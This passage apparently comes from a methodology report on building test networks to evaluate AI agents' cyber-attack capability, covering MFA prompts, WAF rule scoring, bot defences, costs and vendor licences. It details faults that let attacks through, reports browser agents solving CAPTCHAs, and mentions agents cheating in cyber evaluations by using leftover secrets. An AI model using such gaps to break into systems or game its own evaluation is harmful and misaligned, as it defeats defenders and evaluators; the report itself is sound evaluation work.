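MFA is on in every cell of this table, and the agent's skill is the same throughout, since it only enters a password it already has. Two laboratories could test the same model on the same network and reach opposite conclusions because one made its simulated employee more likely to approve prompts. Persistence also helps under this rule. At a 2% approval rate with no blocking, an agent that sends 100 prompts gets in 87% of the time.

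A realistic approval rate is hard to determine. Microsoft has found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, 20 independent prompts would let the agent in 18% of the time. But that figure covers only first requests, and by the tenth people may be more suspicious or more worn down.

It also matters whether the script treats each approval as independent. Suppose that 2% of staff approve every prompt and the rest approve none. Sending 20 prompts to one randomly chosen employee then works only 2% of the time, while sending one prompt to each of 20 employees works about a third of the time. A script that makes a fresh random choice for every prompt would give both attacks the same success rate.

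Some MFA products reduce the problem by requiring the user to type a number from the login screen into her phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching* explains that a user who can't see the login screen can't approve the request. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft made this standard for its app's prompts, including those for password resets. If the range imitates such a product, the simulated employee should never approve an unexpected prompt unless the agent can send her the number and persuade her to enter it. A script that just presses "approve" would reproduce a weakness the product no longer has.

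The result at 0% is probably the best main result, because it depends only on the technology and the agent's actions. Evaluators who also want to study human error can run the other rates as separate conditions and state the rule in the defence profile. They should decide in advance which prompts the script will approve and use the same list for every model, so that no model scores higher just because its simulated employee happened to approve more prompts.

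### Faults that make the login decorative

It is easy to build a login system that runs but stops nobody, and leftover secrets are one cause. The set-up script needs every employee's MFA secret to enrol the accounts, and a copy can easily remain on a shared drive or in a backup of the identity provider's settings. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so builders should expect an agent to use anything they leave behind. Evaluators should search every machine within the agent's reach for copies of the secrets before the first run. They can also detect the use of a leftover secret by comparing the identity provider's log with the simulated phone's, looking for accepted codes that the phone never produced. If an agent breaks into the identity provider and reads the secrets there, that is a legitimate attack, because a real attacker could do the same.

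Old protocols can let a user in with a password alone. For example, the mail server may accept passwords directly from mail programs without involving the identity provider. Keycloak also has a second login route, the direct grant, in which an application collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token. This route has its own settings, so adding passkeys to the browser login does not add them to the direct grant. Similarly, if the builder allows a Kerberos ticket as an alternative to the login form, an employee with a ticket is never asked for a code. Many companies would accept that on office computers, but the profile should mention it. Builders can find these gaps by trying a correct password without a second factor on every service in the range. Keycloak can also list in each token the methods that the user completed, so a token that lists only a password reveals the gap during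 a run.

An administrator account that is exempt from MFA is often left over from installation, when the builder needed to log in before MFA was working. Keycloak's standard login asks only enrolled users for a code, so the account still works with just its password, and nothing on the settings page looks wrong. The administration pages also share a network port with the ordinary login unless the builders separate them, so the agent may be able to reach them. Builders can find exempt accounts by listing every account without a second factor, or by testing the login for each administrator account, preferably with a tester who did not build the range.

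Clock drift makes the defence look stronger than it is. Evaluators usually reset a range by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of each virtual machine, and a restored machine's clock may still show the time of the snapshot. An identity provider whose clock is ten minutes behind the simulated phone's rejects every correct code, even one the agent obtained fairly. Kerberos also stops working, normally once clocks differ by more than five minutes. These failures lock out the scripted employees too, so evaluators should have each of them log in before the agent starts.

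The fix is to synchronise the clocks after every reset. Widening the time window instead would weaken the defence, because allowing ten intervals on either side rather than the default of one makes 21 codes valid at any moment instead of 3. Builders should also take the snapshot with nobody logged in, because a session saved in it may become valid again with each reset.

Hardware protections are the hardest to reproduce. On a real laptop, a security chip can hold a passkey so that malicious software may be able to use it but can't copy it. The key in a virtual authenticator exists only in software, so an agent that controls the computer may be able to copy it and log in from elsewhere. The logs would then show the same passkey in use on two machines. Windows has related protections that depend on features of the processor, including Credential Guard, which Zero Energy lacked. These may not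 start inside a virtual machine even when enabled in the settings, so builders should check on each machine that they are actually running.

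## Running web application firewalls and bot defences inside the test network

At the fictional engineering firm, a request from the internet must pass through the WAF and the bot defence before it reaches Keycloak's login page. Good WAFs are available as free software that runs on one machine without an outside connection. Commercial bot defence is much harder to put in a range because it depends on its vendor's servers and on data the vendor has collected elsewhere on the internet. A sealed range can reproduce only a small part of it.

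### How a WAF scores a request

A rule-based WAF splits a request into its address, headers, cookies and form fields, then compares these parts with a list of rules, each describing a sign of attack. Many products use or adapt a free list called the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS). CRS needs an engine to run it, usually ModSecurity or the newer Coraza. Cassar, writing for the security company Peakhour, notes that the CRS project recommends Coraza for new installations, and that engines can differ in how they handle request bodies and some rules. The defence profile should therefore name the engine as well as the rules.

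A request can match a rule without being blocked. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each match adds points to a running total: 5 for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. The WAF runs the header rules and then the body rules before comparing the total with a threshold, which is 5 by default. If the total reaches the threshold, the WAF refuses the request, normally with a 403 error. In log-only mode, it calculates the same total and records the matches but lets every request through.

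Suppose an agent sends a form to the firm's customer portal, and the header that should give the form's length reads "12a". CRS rule 920160 matches any length that contains something other than digits. It is a critical rule, so the total rises to 5. No rule matches the form itself, but the total already meets the threshold of 5, so the WAF blocks the request. With a threshold of 7, the request would get through.

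The WAF scores the application's responses separately, with a default threshold of 4. This second check can stop an agent from reading stolen data, but by then the application has already carried out the request. An agent that receives a 403 may still have changed something on the server, so evaluators shouldn't count every 403 as a failed attack.

### Paranoia levels

CRS has four paranoia levels, and each adds rules to the level below. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, level 1 suits anyone with a web server and needs very little tuning. Level 2 suits sites with real user data, such as an online shop. Level 3 offers security suited to online banking, and level 4 is for an organisation's "crown jewels". Levels 3 and 4 block a lot of legitimate traffic until someone tunes them.

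The paranoia level determines how many rules run, while the threshold determines how many points it takes to block a request. Three invented requests show how the two settings interact:

| Request | Rules it matches | Level 1, threshold 5 | Level 2, threshold 5 | Level 2, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed header | One critical rule at level 1 | Blocked (5) | Blocked (5) | Passes (5) |
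| Customer's harmless message | A notice at level 1 and a warning at level 2 | Passes (2) | Blocked (5) | Passes (5) |
| Attempt to inject database commands | Three critical rules at level 1 | Blocked (15) | Blocked (15) | Blocked (15) |

Raising the threshold to 10 lets the customer's message through, but it also lets the malformed header through. OWASP CRS advises against this. More than 50 rules cover database attacks, so a real database attack can easily score 15 or 20, but some rarer attacks match only one rule and never score more than 5. It is better to keep the threshold at 5 and correct the rule that wrongly flagged the message.

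The engineering firm's basic profile would use level 1, the default. Its hardened profile would use level 2, which OWASP CRS suggests for personal data, because the portal holds customers' names and addresses. Each profile also needs the CRS version number. Version 4 moved many rules to higher levels, so level 1 may now miss some attacks it caught in version 3.3 (OWASP CRS, 2026).

CRS can also run the rules of a higher level without counting them towards blocking. A builder could block at level 1 and log at level 2, then check how many of a successful agent's requests the stricter level would have blocked. This takes little extra work, but it can't show that the agent would have failed at level 2, because a blocked agent may try something else.

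Early blocking, an optional setting, refuses some requests after checking only their headers. This saves computing time, but the log then lacks any rule matches from the bodies of those requests. Evaluators usually need complete logs more than speed, so they should leave the setting off.

### Self-hosted and managed firewalls

A vendor runs a managed WAF on its own network, in front of the customer's website. It can include protections that CRS lacks, such as Cloudflare's machine-learning score, which can mark a request as malicious even when no rule matches. But the agent's traffic has to leave the test network to reach the vendor. The vendor may also change the rules between runs, charge for the service and restrict testing.

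A managed version of CRS may also behave differently from the original. Cloudflare implements CRS 3.3.0, while the project now recommends 4.25.0. Cloudflare's *Concepts* lists thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. If the rules use their standard scores, a request needs eight critical matches to be blocked at 40. OWASP CRS says that this is not a proper implementation and will let attacks through. The criticism seems fair of CRS alone, but customers can also run Cloudflare's own rules, which may block a request that scores only 5.

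In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) give a useful example of how to set up several WAFs for comparison. They put five in front of the same small web applications, left each on its default settings to match what typical users have, and published the configurations.

| WAF | Where it ran | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF | Amazon's load balancer | Amazon's own rules and CRS 3.0 |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare's network, Pro plan | Cloudflare's own rules and its version of CRS |
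| Google Cloud Armor | Google's load balancer | Only the rules against database commands and injected scripts, at sensitivity level 1 |
| Azure WAF | Microsoft's Application Gateway | CRS 3.0 |
| ModSecurity | Plugin for the NGINX web server | CRS 3.0 at paranoia level 1 |

All five WAFs used default settings, but they did not offer the same protection. Akhavani and colleagues argue that the rules had little effect on their results, because they used simple attacks and had confirmed that every WAF blocked them when unmodified. That is a good argument when researchers choose the attacks, but an AI agent chooses its own, and Cloud Armor in this configuration would have no rules against many of the attacks the agent might try. A range that compares WAFs should therefore have each one cover the same families of attack, or list the families that each covers.

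Two of the study's precautions are worth copying. Before the experiment, Akhavani and colleagues sent each WAF a plain attack to confirm that it blocked something. They also logged what the application received, and counted a success only if the application had parsed the request and found the attack in it. Without that check, more than half of their altered requests might have counted as successes, because WAFs let through many malformed requests that no application can read.

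Self-hosted CRS is the better choice for most ranges because it works without internet access and changes only when the builders update it. A managed WAF makes sense when the evaluation's claim is about that specific product.

### Tuning a WAF without customers

If the agent is the only visitor to the test network, nobody would notice a WAF that blocks every request, and the agent's failure would look like evidence of a strong defence. Evaluators should therefore report the WAF's false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks, alongside the agent's results.

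Some false positives are normal. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* explains that a new installation isn't configured for the applications behind it, so it may flag their ordinary requests as attacks. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a widely used tutorial, warns that there can be thousands of false positives at the higher paranoia levels. Administrators remove them by writing rule exclusions, which switch off a rule completely or only for a particular page or form field. This tuning can take many weeks at level 4, so a range that runs level 4 without it has a stricter firewall than almost any working company.

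netnea also points out that there is no use in learning to tune on a lab server without traffic, and it supplies log files to practise on. Those logs come from other applications, so the builders of a range have to generate their own. The scripted staff and customers can log in, search, place orders, upload drawings and reset passwords. Their text should be as awkward as real text, with surnames like O'Brien and technical notes that look a bit like code, because such details tend to set off rules.

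The builders then need two separate recordings of this traffic. They send the first through the WAF in log-only mode and write exclusions for the harmless requests that scored 5 or more. Then they switch to blocking mode, send the second recording, and count the blocked requests. They should report the count from the second recording because they wrote the exclusions to fit the first. Builders should count blocks in the WAF's log, since the application may reject requests for other reasons, such as session tokens that may have expired before the replay.

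Suppose the WAF blocks 20 of the 10,000 requests in the second recording, a rate of 0.2%. If a customer's visit involves 50 requests and the blocks fall at random, about 10% of visits would run into one. In practice, the blocks are likely to cluster. If all 20 come from the form for uploading drawings, most customers will notice nothing, but those who need the form may never get through. It is therefore better to report the share of ordinary tasks that customers could complete as well as the share of requests blocked.

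Every exclusion also slightly weakens the firewall against the agent. If a builder fixes one upload form by switching off a rule for the whole site, the rule no longer protects the login page. Exclusions should be as narrow as possible, and the defence profile should list them.

### What bot defences observe

Bot defences can check a visitor's network address, browser, request rate, mouse movements and typing. If it is still unclear whether the visitor is a bot, they may present a challenge, such as a picture puzzle. An address's reputation can also count against harmless visitors. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says people can be refused because they share a network with an abuser or because their address was recently linked to suspicious activity.

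Most of the evidence that bot defences use is missing in an isolated network. Private IP addresses have no reputation. The vendor's script can't load, and the website can't check with the vendor whether a visitor passed. The simulated customers have no history on other websites to set them apart from the agent. Recording the vendor's verdicts doesn't solve the problem. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a silent check calculates its verdict from a live session and leaves no puzzle to store and replay.

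The builders can still limit requests per address and per account, since that needs no outside information. They can also add a self-hosted challenge that makes the browser do a short calculation before showing the login page. This stops scripts that can't run the calculation, but it doesn't distinguish an agent's browser from a customer's. The "browser challenges" entry in the engineering firm's hardened profile should say that the challenges are local. Results from this range can support claims about rate limits, but not about commercial bot defences.

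Companies' own test environments often lack bot defences, so an evaluation that copies one will often lack them too. Okta, for example, offers no way to exempt automated tests from its CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to tell people from machines. It advises customers to switch the CAPTCHA off during tests or to set up a separate environment without it.

### Why test keys don't help

Vendors offer test keys so developers can check whether a page works with the bot defence installed. A key has a public part, which goes in the page, and a secret part, which the website uses to verify the visitor's token. Almost all test keys return a fixed answer, which limits their use in a range. The details below come from Cloudflare's *Testing*, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google Cloud and hCaptcha's *Developer Guide*.

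| Product | Type of key | Answer | Runs the real check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Public test keys | Always passes, always blocks or always shows a challenge, depending on the key | No |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Public test keys | Always passes, with a warning on the page | No |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Ordinary key reserved for testing | A score, which may be inaccurate without real traffic | Yes |
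| reCAPTCHA from Google Cloud | Key created with test options | A score the developer chose, or a challenge nobody can solve | No |
| hCaptcha | Public test keys | Never shows a challenge and always passes | No |
| hCaptcha Enterprise | Public test keys | Always "safe user" or always "bot detected", depending on the key | No |

An always-pass key gives the agent a bot defence that can't stop it, while an always-block key locks out customers as well as the agent. Either way, the builder has decided the result in advance, so the defence profile should not list the product as a defence. hCaptcha warns that its test keys give no protection against bots.

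Test keys have one good use, which is letting evaluators observe how an agent reacts to a challenge. Turnstile has a test key that forces one, so evaluators can see, for example, whether the agent gives up or looks for another way in. The page still has to load the vendor's script from the internet. The agent may also realise that it is in a test, because the keys are in public documentation and the reCAPTCHA v2 widget displays a warning.

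### Live bot defences in *Broken Gates*

Ousat and colleagues avoided these problems by putting real bot defences on their own websites. They built seven login pages, each with a different configuration of hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA or Turnstile, and kept them on the public internet for over eight months before the final tests. Some configurations show puzzles, while others check visitors silently, which seems to be more common. The researchers found at least one of these products on the landing pages of 35,786 of about 350,000 popular websites, and 67% of those used reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle.

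Six ready-made browser agents each got 20 attempts to log in to each page. Each agent had a valid username and password and was instructed to try to solve any challenge it met. An attempt succeeded only if the agent satisfied the bot defence and submitted the form. The researchers checked the final page by hand rather than relying on the agent's own report.

Some agents could pass the picture puzzles, and several could pass Turnstile, but only one consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers also tested seven commercial services that solve challenges for a fee, with 100 trials for each service and defence. Every service that supported reCAPTCHA v2 or Turnstile passed it in every trial. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the services' average success rate was 23%, and the best service reached 63%.

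Two agents never logged in to any page. Manus failed in all 20 attempts on every defence. Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in assistant, declined to fill in or submit the forms because of concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues attributed these refusals to a safety policy and left Comet out of the chart of results. They were right to leave it out, because the refusals came from model safeguards, and counting them as failures would credit the bot defences with stopping Comet. The refusals also don't show whether Comet could have logged in if it had tried.

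Manus's failures are better evidence about the defences, but they are not conclusive. All seven pages had a bot defence, so there is no baseline for how often Manus could complete the same form without one. Ousat and colleagues saw it find the puzzles and fail to solve them, which suggests that the puzzles were the obstacle on those pages. Even 0 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17% (95% confidence interval), which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

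Further experiments showed how much the result can depend on things other than the model. Ousat and colleagues changed the browser set-up of four agents and kept the rest of each agent the same. Against reCAPTCHA v3, each of the four went from no successes in 20 attempts to at least 18. They then ran two of these agents with four different language models, making 100 attempts with each pairing. Depending on the pairing, between 55% and 99% of attempts ended in a completed login, and every failure came from the agent not finishing the form rather than from reCAPTCHA rejecting it.

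Evaluators should describe the agent's browser as part of its starting position. They should also record whether the defence blocked the agent, the agent failed to finish the task or the agent declined to try, because a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

The study's results may not fully apply to a busy company. The scoring is secret and can change. The test pages received harmless visits only a few times a week, and Google says reCAPTCHA v3 needs real traffic for accurate scores, so the same agents might do better or worse on a popular site. The four language models in the last experiment are well behind current ones, though this matters less if the browser determines the verdict.

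Evaluators who need evidence about commercial bot defence could run a similar live test on their own website, with the vendor's permission. The website should hold nothing of value and have no connection to the range. It also needs a login page without a bot defence, to provide the baseline that *Broken Gates* lacked. Evaluators should report the live test and range results side by side. Multiplying the two success rates would assume that an agent's success against the bot defence is unrelated to its success in the rest of the attack.

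### Faults that leave the perimeter open

A defence can be installed, running and listed in the profile while the agent walks straight past it. These are the faults to look for:

| Fault | Sign | Check before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| WAF in log-only mode | The log shows high scores, but the agent never receives a 403 | Send a known test attack and expect a 403 |
| Threshold left high after tuning | Blocking is on, but requests that score well above 5 get through | Read the threshold on the running WAF and send an attack that scores exactly 5 |
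| Direct route to the server behind the WAF | The application's log contains outside requests that the WAF's log lacks | Try to reach the server's own address from the agent's machine |
| Allow-listed test address | The agent never meets a challenge or a limit, but other machines do | Repeat the checks from the agent's machine |
| Website never verifies the challenge token | Logins succeed without a valid token | Submit the login form with the token missing |
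| WAF hides visitors' addresses | Every request seems to come from one address, and one visitor's limit locks out everyone | Log in from two machines and compare the recorded addresses |
| reCAPTCHA v3 over its quota | Every visitor scores exactly 0.9 | Set an alarm for the "Over free quota" message |

It is easy to leave a WAF in log-only mode by mistake. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* includes a sample configuration for running the WAF in a container (a ready-made software package). The sample sets the engine to log-only mode, so it blocks nothing until the builder changes that line, even though the documentation says that starting the container will instantly protect the server. The documentation also supplies a harmless test request that should return a 403 once blocking is on.

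A high threshold is harder to spot because the WAF is in blocking mode. Administrators often start tuning with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it in steps as they remove false positives. If the builders run out of time halfway, the WAF may stop obvious attacks that match many rules but miss those that match only one. A test attack that scores 20 would not reveal the fault, so the check needs a request that scores exactly 5.

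Direct routes to the application often remain from when the builders needed to reach it before the WAF was working. A network rule that lets the portal's server accept outside web traffic only from the WAF fixes this. The router fault in Zero Energy was a similar problem. Evaluators should also check when the direct requests began, because an agent that has taken over a machine inside the network may be able to reach the server without crossing the WAF, as it could at many real companies.

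Developers use allow-lists to stop bot defences from blocking their automated tests. Cloudflare's *Exclude Turnstile from E2E tests* shows how to recognise test traffic by its address or a header and give it an always-pass key. TrustCaptcha's *Testing the CAPTCHA* describes a list of addresses that always receive a bot score of 0 and skip the challenge. In a range, builders often run tests from the machine the agent will later use. If they forget to remove the exemption, the bot defence will challenge the simulated customers but not the agent.

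The quota fault affects only live tests with the older version of reCAPTCHA v3. Google allows a million free checks a month, after which the service may give every visitor a score of 0.9 for the rest of the month. The usual threshold is 0.5, so every visitor would pass. Ten agent runs that each trigger 100,000 checks would use up the allowance, and later runs that month might face no bot defence.

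## What the defences cost and what their licences allow

The price of a defence can affect an evaluation's results as well as its budget, as with reCAPTCHA's free quota. Contracts can also affect both, because some forbid the kind of attack that a defended range elicits and some forbid publishing the outcome.

### Costs that grow with runs or with copies

The main costs of an evaluation with defences are licences, computing, specialists' time to build it, maintenance and model usage. Evaluators can run several copies of a range in parallel to save time, so they need to know which costs grow with the number of runs and which with the number of copies.

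The AI company charges for tokens, so the cost of model usage grows with the number of runs. Building time depends on how many machines and defences the range has. It doesn't grow with the number of runs or copies, since a script that builds one copy can usually build ten. Maintenance depends mainly on how long the range stays in use, because products need updates and any update can break something.

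The cost of computing depends on whether the evaluators rent or buy their machines. Sixty day-long runs on a 40-machine network use 57,600 machine-hours, whether one copy of the network runs for 60 days or ten copies run for six. Evaluators who rent machines by the hour pay about the same either way, but those who buy servers need about ten times as much hardware for ten copies. Licence fees charged per server, device or user also rise with the number of copies, while fees charged per web request rise with the number of runs.

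### What the vendors charge

The list prices below come from Okta, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft's *Windows Server pricing and licensing* and CrowdStrike's *Tailored bundles to stop breaches*. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, an endpoint protection product.

| Product | List price | Minimums and limits | By quote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, for staff | $6, $14 or $17 per user a month | $1,500 a year, with annual billing | The two highest suites |
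| AWS WAF | $5 a month per rule list, $1 a month per rule or rule group, $0.60 per million requests | No upfront commitment | None of the features used here |
| AWS Bot Control | $10 a month, plus $1 or $10 per million requests above a free allowance | Needs AWS WAF | None of the features used here |
| Windows Server 2025 | $1,176 (Standard) or $6,771 (Datacenter) per 16 cores | Every user or device needs an access licence as well | Resellers set the final price |
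| CrowdStrike Falcon | $7.99 to $19.99 per device a month, or $59.99 to $184.99 a year | At most 100 devices on the cheapest plan | The plan that CrowdStrike's staff manage |

Okta bills annually, so a team that needs the identity provider for one month pays for twelve. Adaptive MFA, which considers device and location, is an extra with the $6 suite but is included in the $14 suite. The $14 suite would cost $50,400 a year for the engineering firm's 300 staff. Portal customers would need a separate Okta product that starts at $3,000 a month on an annual contract, so leaving them on Keycloak is cheaper.

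AWS charges by the hour and by the request, which suits short evaluations, except for its protection against password guessing. After 10,000 free login requests a month, AWS charges $1,000 per million for the next two million. An agent that makes 60,000 guesses in a run adds about $60 to the bill. Because the total depends partly on how many guesses the agent makes, builders would benefit from a spending alarm.

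Some bot defences have no public price. According to Cloudflare's *Business*, the company sells its full Bot Management product only to Enterprise customers and gives Business customers a simpler one called Super Bot Fight Mode. A range on a Business plan tests a different defence from the one a large company may have, so the defence profile should name the plan.

Which Windows edition is cheaper depends on the number of virtual machines. A Standard licence covers two, so ten virtual machines on a 16-core server need five licences, which cost $5,880. An eleventh machine raises the cost to $7,056, more than a Datacenter licence, which covers an unlimited number. Organisations may pay much less than the list price. Virginia Tech, a US university, lists the same Datacenter pack at $1,394.

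### A budget for 60 runs

Suppose evaluators test three models on the engineering firm's range, with ten runs per model in each of the defended and undefended arms. Each of the 60 runs takes a day, including the reset. With two copies of the range, each on its own 32-core server, the evaluators finish in 30 days. Only one copy has its defences on at any time, and the two swap regularly, so the evaluators need only one set of commercial defences.

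The budget assumes that each server rents for $1,500 a month and a specialist charges $1,000 a day. Both are round numbers, not quotes. The budget also allows eight days for maintenance and 100 working days for building, which is about what one person can work in the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy.

| Cost | Self-hosted defences | Commercial defences | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|
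| Windows licences | $32,500 | $32,500 | Copies |
| Staff identity provider | $0 (Keycloak) | $50,400 (Okta, one year) | Accounts |
| WAF and bot defence | $0 (CRS and local limits) | $2,000 (AWS, three months) | Requests |
| Endpoint protection | $0 (Wazuh and Windows' own antivirus) | $2,400 (Falcon's $19.99 plan, three months) | Machines |
| Computing | $3,000 | $3,000 | Copies and months |
| Building | $100,000 | $100,000 | Number of machines and defences |
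| Maintenance | $8,000 | $8,000 | Months in use |
| Model usage | $10,080 | $10,080 | Runs |
| **Total** | **about $154,000** | **about $208,000** | |

The Windows figure covers four 16-core Datacenter packs and access licences for 80 devices. Counting devices avoids having to decide whether a scripted employee is a "user". Microsoft's *Windows Server 2025 Standard*, an online store page, lists a Standard pack with ten access licences at $1,848, which implies about $67 for each access licence. To keep the sum simple, the firm's laptops also run Windows Server. Desktop versions of Windows would need their own licences.

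Most of the estimated AWS cost is for protecting the portal's login page. This comes to about $1,800, assuming the agent makes 60,000 password guesses in each of the 30 defended runs. The rules, Bot Control and ten million ordinary requests add about $150. The budget leaves out AWS's charge for the load balancer or similar service that the WAF attaches to.

Okta accounts for most of the $54,000 gap between the two totals. With 50 staff accounts instead of 300, it would cost $8,400, but the agent would have fewer weak passwords to find. The assumption that both versions take equally long to build may be wrong, because self-hosted defences need more tuning, while commercial ones need legal review and a controlled connection to the vendor. The commercial products would have to save about 55 days of specialist work to justify their extra cost, which seems unlikely because most of the building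 time goes into the network behind them.

The model usage figure is the least certain because it multiplies 60 runs by $168, the median cost of successful runs on another range. Defended runs may take longer, and an agent that never succeeds may run until it reaches its token limit. A median is also a poor basis for a total, since a few very long runs can pull the average well above it. Even if the average were three times $168, model usage would cost about $30,000, less than a third of the building cost.

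Evaluators who have already paid for a range should usually spend any extra money on more runs before more copies of the range, unless they need an answer before a model's release. Another 60 runs on the same two self-hosted copies would add about $21,000 for another month of computing, maintenance and model usage. Two more copies would finish the original 60 runs in half the time, but would add about $32,500 for Windows licences at list price.

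### Trial licences and "internal use"

Okta's free-trial terms (2024), revised on 23 September, allow up to ten users. Its free developer plan has the same limit and is for non-production use, which arguably includes a range. Ten accounts may be enough for a test with one stolen password.

Okta's developer plan has a default limit of 100 logins a minute, while paid plans start at 600. An agent that guesses passwords would face a stricter limit than at a paying company, so using the cheaper licence would change the result. Anyone who creates an account also accepts the developer agreement on behalf of their employer, so an engineer who signs up to try the product may accept terms that the evaluator's lawyers have never seen.

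CrowdStrike limits trial use to "Internal Use by Customer employees only", which excludes contractors who help build the range. Its definition of internal use is a bigger obstacle because it also applies to paid licences. The definition covers a customer's "own internal information security purposes" and excludes use for anyone else's benefit or for developing a product or service.

An AI company that tests its model before release may be developing a product, and a government institute that tests models for the public may be acting for others' benefit. Both could argue that the licence still allows their work, but paying for a licence doesn't settle the question. Evaluators should describe the planned use to the vendor and get a written answer before they buy.

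Evaluators should also check which version of a contract applies. CrowdStrike's posted terms may be old, because they show no revision date and still refer to the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Okta's *Prior Agreement Versions* (2025) shows that the company replaced its main agreement in February 2025, after using it for three years. It is safest to save a dated copy of the terms the evaluator accepts.

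### Attacking a service that someone else runs

If an evaluation uses a cloud identity provider rather than a self-hosted login page, the agent attacks the vendor's computers instead of the evaluator's own. Those computers may also serve other customers, and having an account on a service does not by itself give permission to attack it.

CrowdStrike's terms forbid customers to "circumvent its functions", attempt unauthorised access to related systems or run stress tests. An agent that succeeds in a defended run may do so by getting past endpoint protection, so the evaluator is more likely to break the contract when the agent performs well.

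Arguing that the agent chose the attack itself probably won't help. Trial terms from Okta (2026), revised on 20 April, count anything an AI agent does for a customer as "activity of the Customer". These terms cover trials of Okta's services for AI agents rather than hacking tests, but other vendors could easily take the same view.

The evaluator therefore needs permission from every outside company whose systems the attack may reach. If the WAF, the login and the web server run on three companies' clouds, all three must consent. Each permission should also state exactly what the evaluator may attack, for example its own accounts but not the vendor's shared administration systems.

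Confidentiality can also be a problem. Falcon sends data about activity on each machine to CrowdStrike, which may use it to improve its products. Under CrowdStrike's terms, data about suspected attackers, including their commands and techniques, is not the customer's confidential information. An evaluator who has promised to keep an unreleased model's attack methods secret could break that promise by leaving Falcon on.

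### Sharing the range and publishing results

Other researchers can check a result more easily if they can run the same range, and the simplest way to share a range is to publish an image of each machine, which is a complete copy of its disk. CrowdStrike's terms forbid customers to "sublicense, distribute or otherwise transfer" the product, so an image with Falcon installed can't go to another laboratory without permission. If an image contains Windows or other commercial software, those licences need checking too. A common solution is to publish the scripts that build the machines and let each laboratory supply its own licensed copies of the software.

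Publishing the results can break a contract even if nobody shares the software. CrowdStrike's customers may compare Falcon with other products for their own use, but they may not "publish any performance data" about it. This restriction may cover AI evaluation results, since "the model got past Falcon in four of ten runs" describes Falcon's performance as well as the model's.

Leaving out the product's name gives the vendor less reason to object, but the ban as worded still applies. The omission also weakens the defence profile, because readers can't tell which product and version the agent faced.

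Okta's main agreement includes "penetration test results" and "benchmarking and product performance data" among each party's confidential information. It does not make clear whether an evaluator's own measurements of Okta belong to Okta or to the evaluator.

The wording also varies between Okta's products and over time. A trial agreement from Okta (2017) barred using the trial for any benchmarking. Terms that Okta (2026) issued in August for its Permiso service restrict benchmarking for competitive purposes, which an AI evaluation usually doesn't have. Neither contract governs a company's ordinary Okta account today, so a builder can't rely on either.

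### The dispute over NSS Labs' test

A lawsuit gives some idea of whether these clauses matter in practice. In 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike considered the tests inaccurate. NSS Labs then ran a public test using a copy of Falcon it got through another company, although CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving third parties access. In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, four days before it planned to present its report at a conference.

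In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. It found no evidence that NSS Labs had known of the other company's contract with CrowdStrike, or that the public test used confidential information from the private one. The judge also reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut a wrong result, and that the public had a strong interest in such tests. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in form contracts that restrict performance assessments.

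The ruling offers AI evaluators limited reassurance. The court decided only whether to stop publication before a trial, not whether a ban on publishing binds someone who has accepted it. NSS Labs said it had never had to click through the terms, but an evaluator who opens an account has usually clicked through them. The law the judge cited covers form contracts, so it may not help an evaluator who has negotiated special terms.

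NSS Labs published its report, which gave Falcon a "caution" rating, and the legal fight went on for two more years. It ended in a settlement, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs retracted the results, apologised and acknowledged that it had tested Falcon without its prevention features properly enabled, which is much like testing a WAF in log-only mode.

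SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* notes that the settlement is confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the contract, the faults in the test or the cost of continuing to litigate led to the settlement. *Injunction & Public Apology*, a page by lawyers who say they acted for CrowdStrike, claims that they later won an injunction and legal fees for enforcing the settlement.

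NSS Labs had also sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, alleging that they conspired to keep products away from independent testers. The defendants that commented denied the allegation, and NSS Labs (2019) announced in December that it had dropped the case.

The contract did not stop publication, but publishing without the vendor's agreement led to years of litigation and ended in a retraction. Configuring the product correctly would have removed the strongest criticism of the test, though it would not have prevented a lawsuit. Evaluators who use a commercial product should ask the vendor to confirm the settings in writing before the first run.

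### Ways to stay within the terms

Open-source software avoids most of these obstacles. Builders can attack their own copies of Keycloak and CRS, publish the results and share the set-up as long as they follow the open-source licences. This is the best option for independence because no vendor can veto the report. However, readers may want to know about the product their own company uses. A reasonable compromise is to do the main comparison with open-source defences and add a smaller set of runs with one commercial product, with the vendor's written permission.

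Under CrowdStrike's terms, a waiver needs the written consent of both parties. A useful permission covers the planned attacks, the use of the product's name, the sharing of logs and the publication of results. It also has to apply whatever the results are. If the vendor can decide whether to allow publication after seeing the results, it can block unfavourable ones, and readers will see only the products that did well. The vendor can still have a fixed period to point out factual errors.

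A partnership goes further, with the vendor supplying licences and engineers. This should make mistakes like NSS Labs' less likely, but it gives the vendor more influence. The engineers may tune the product to the range, or the evaluator may be reluctant to upset a partner whose help it will need again.

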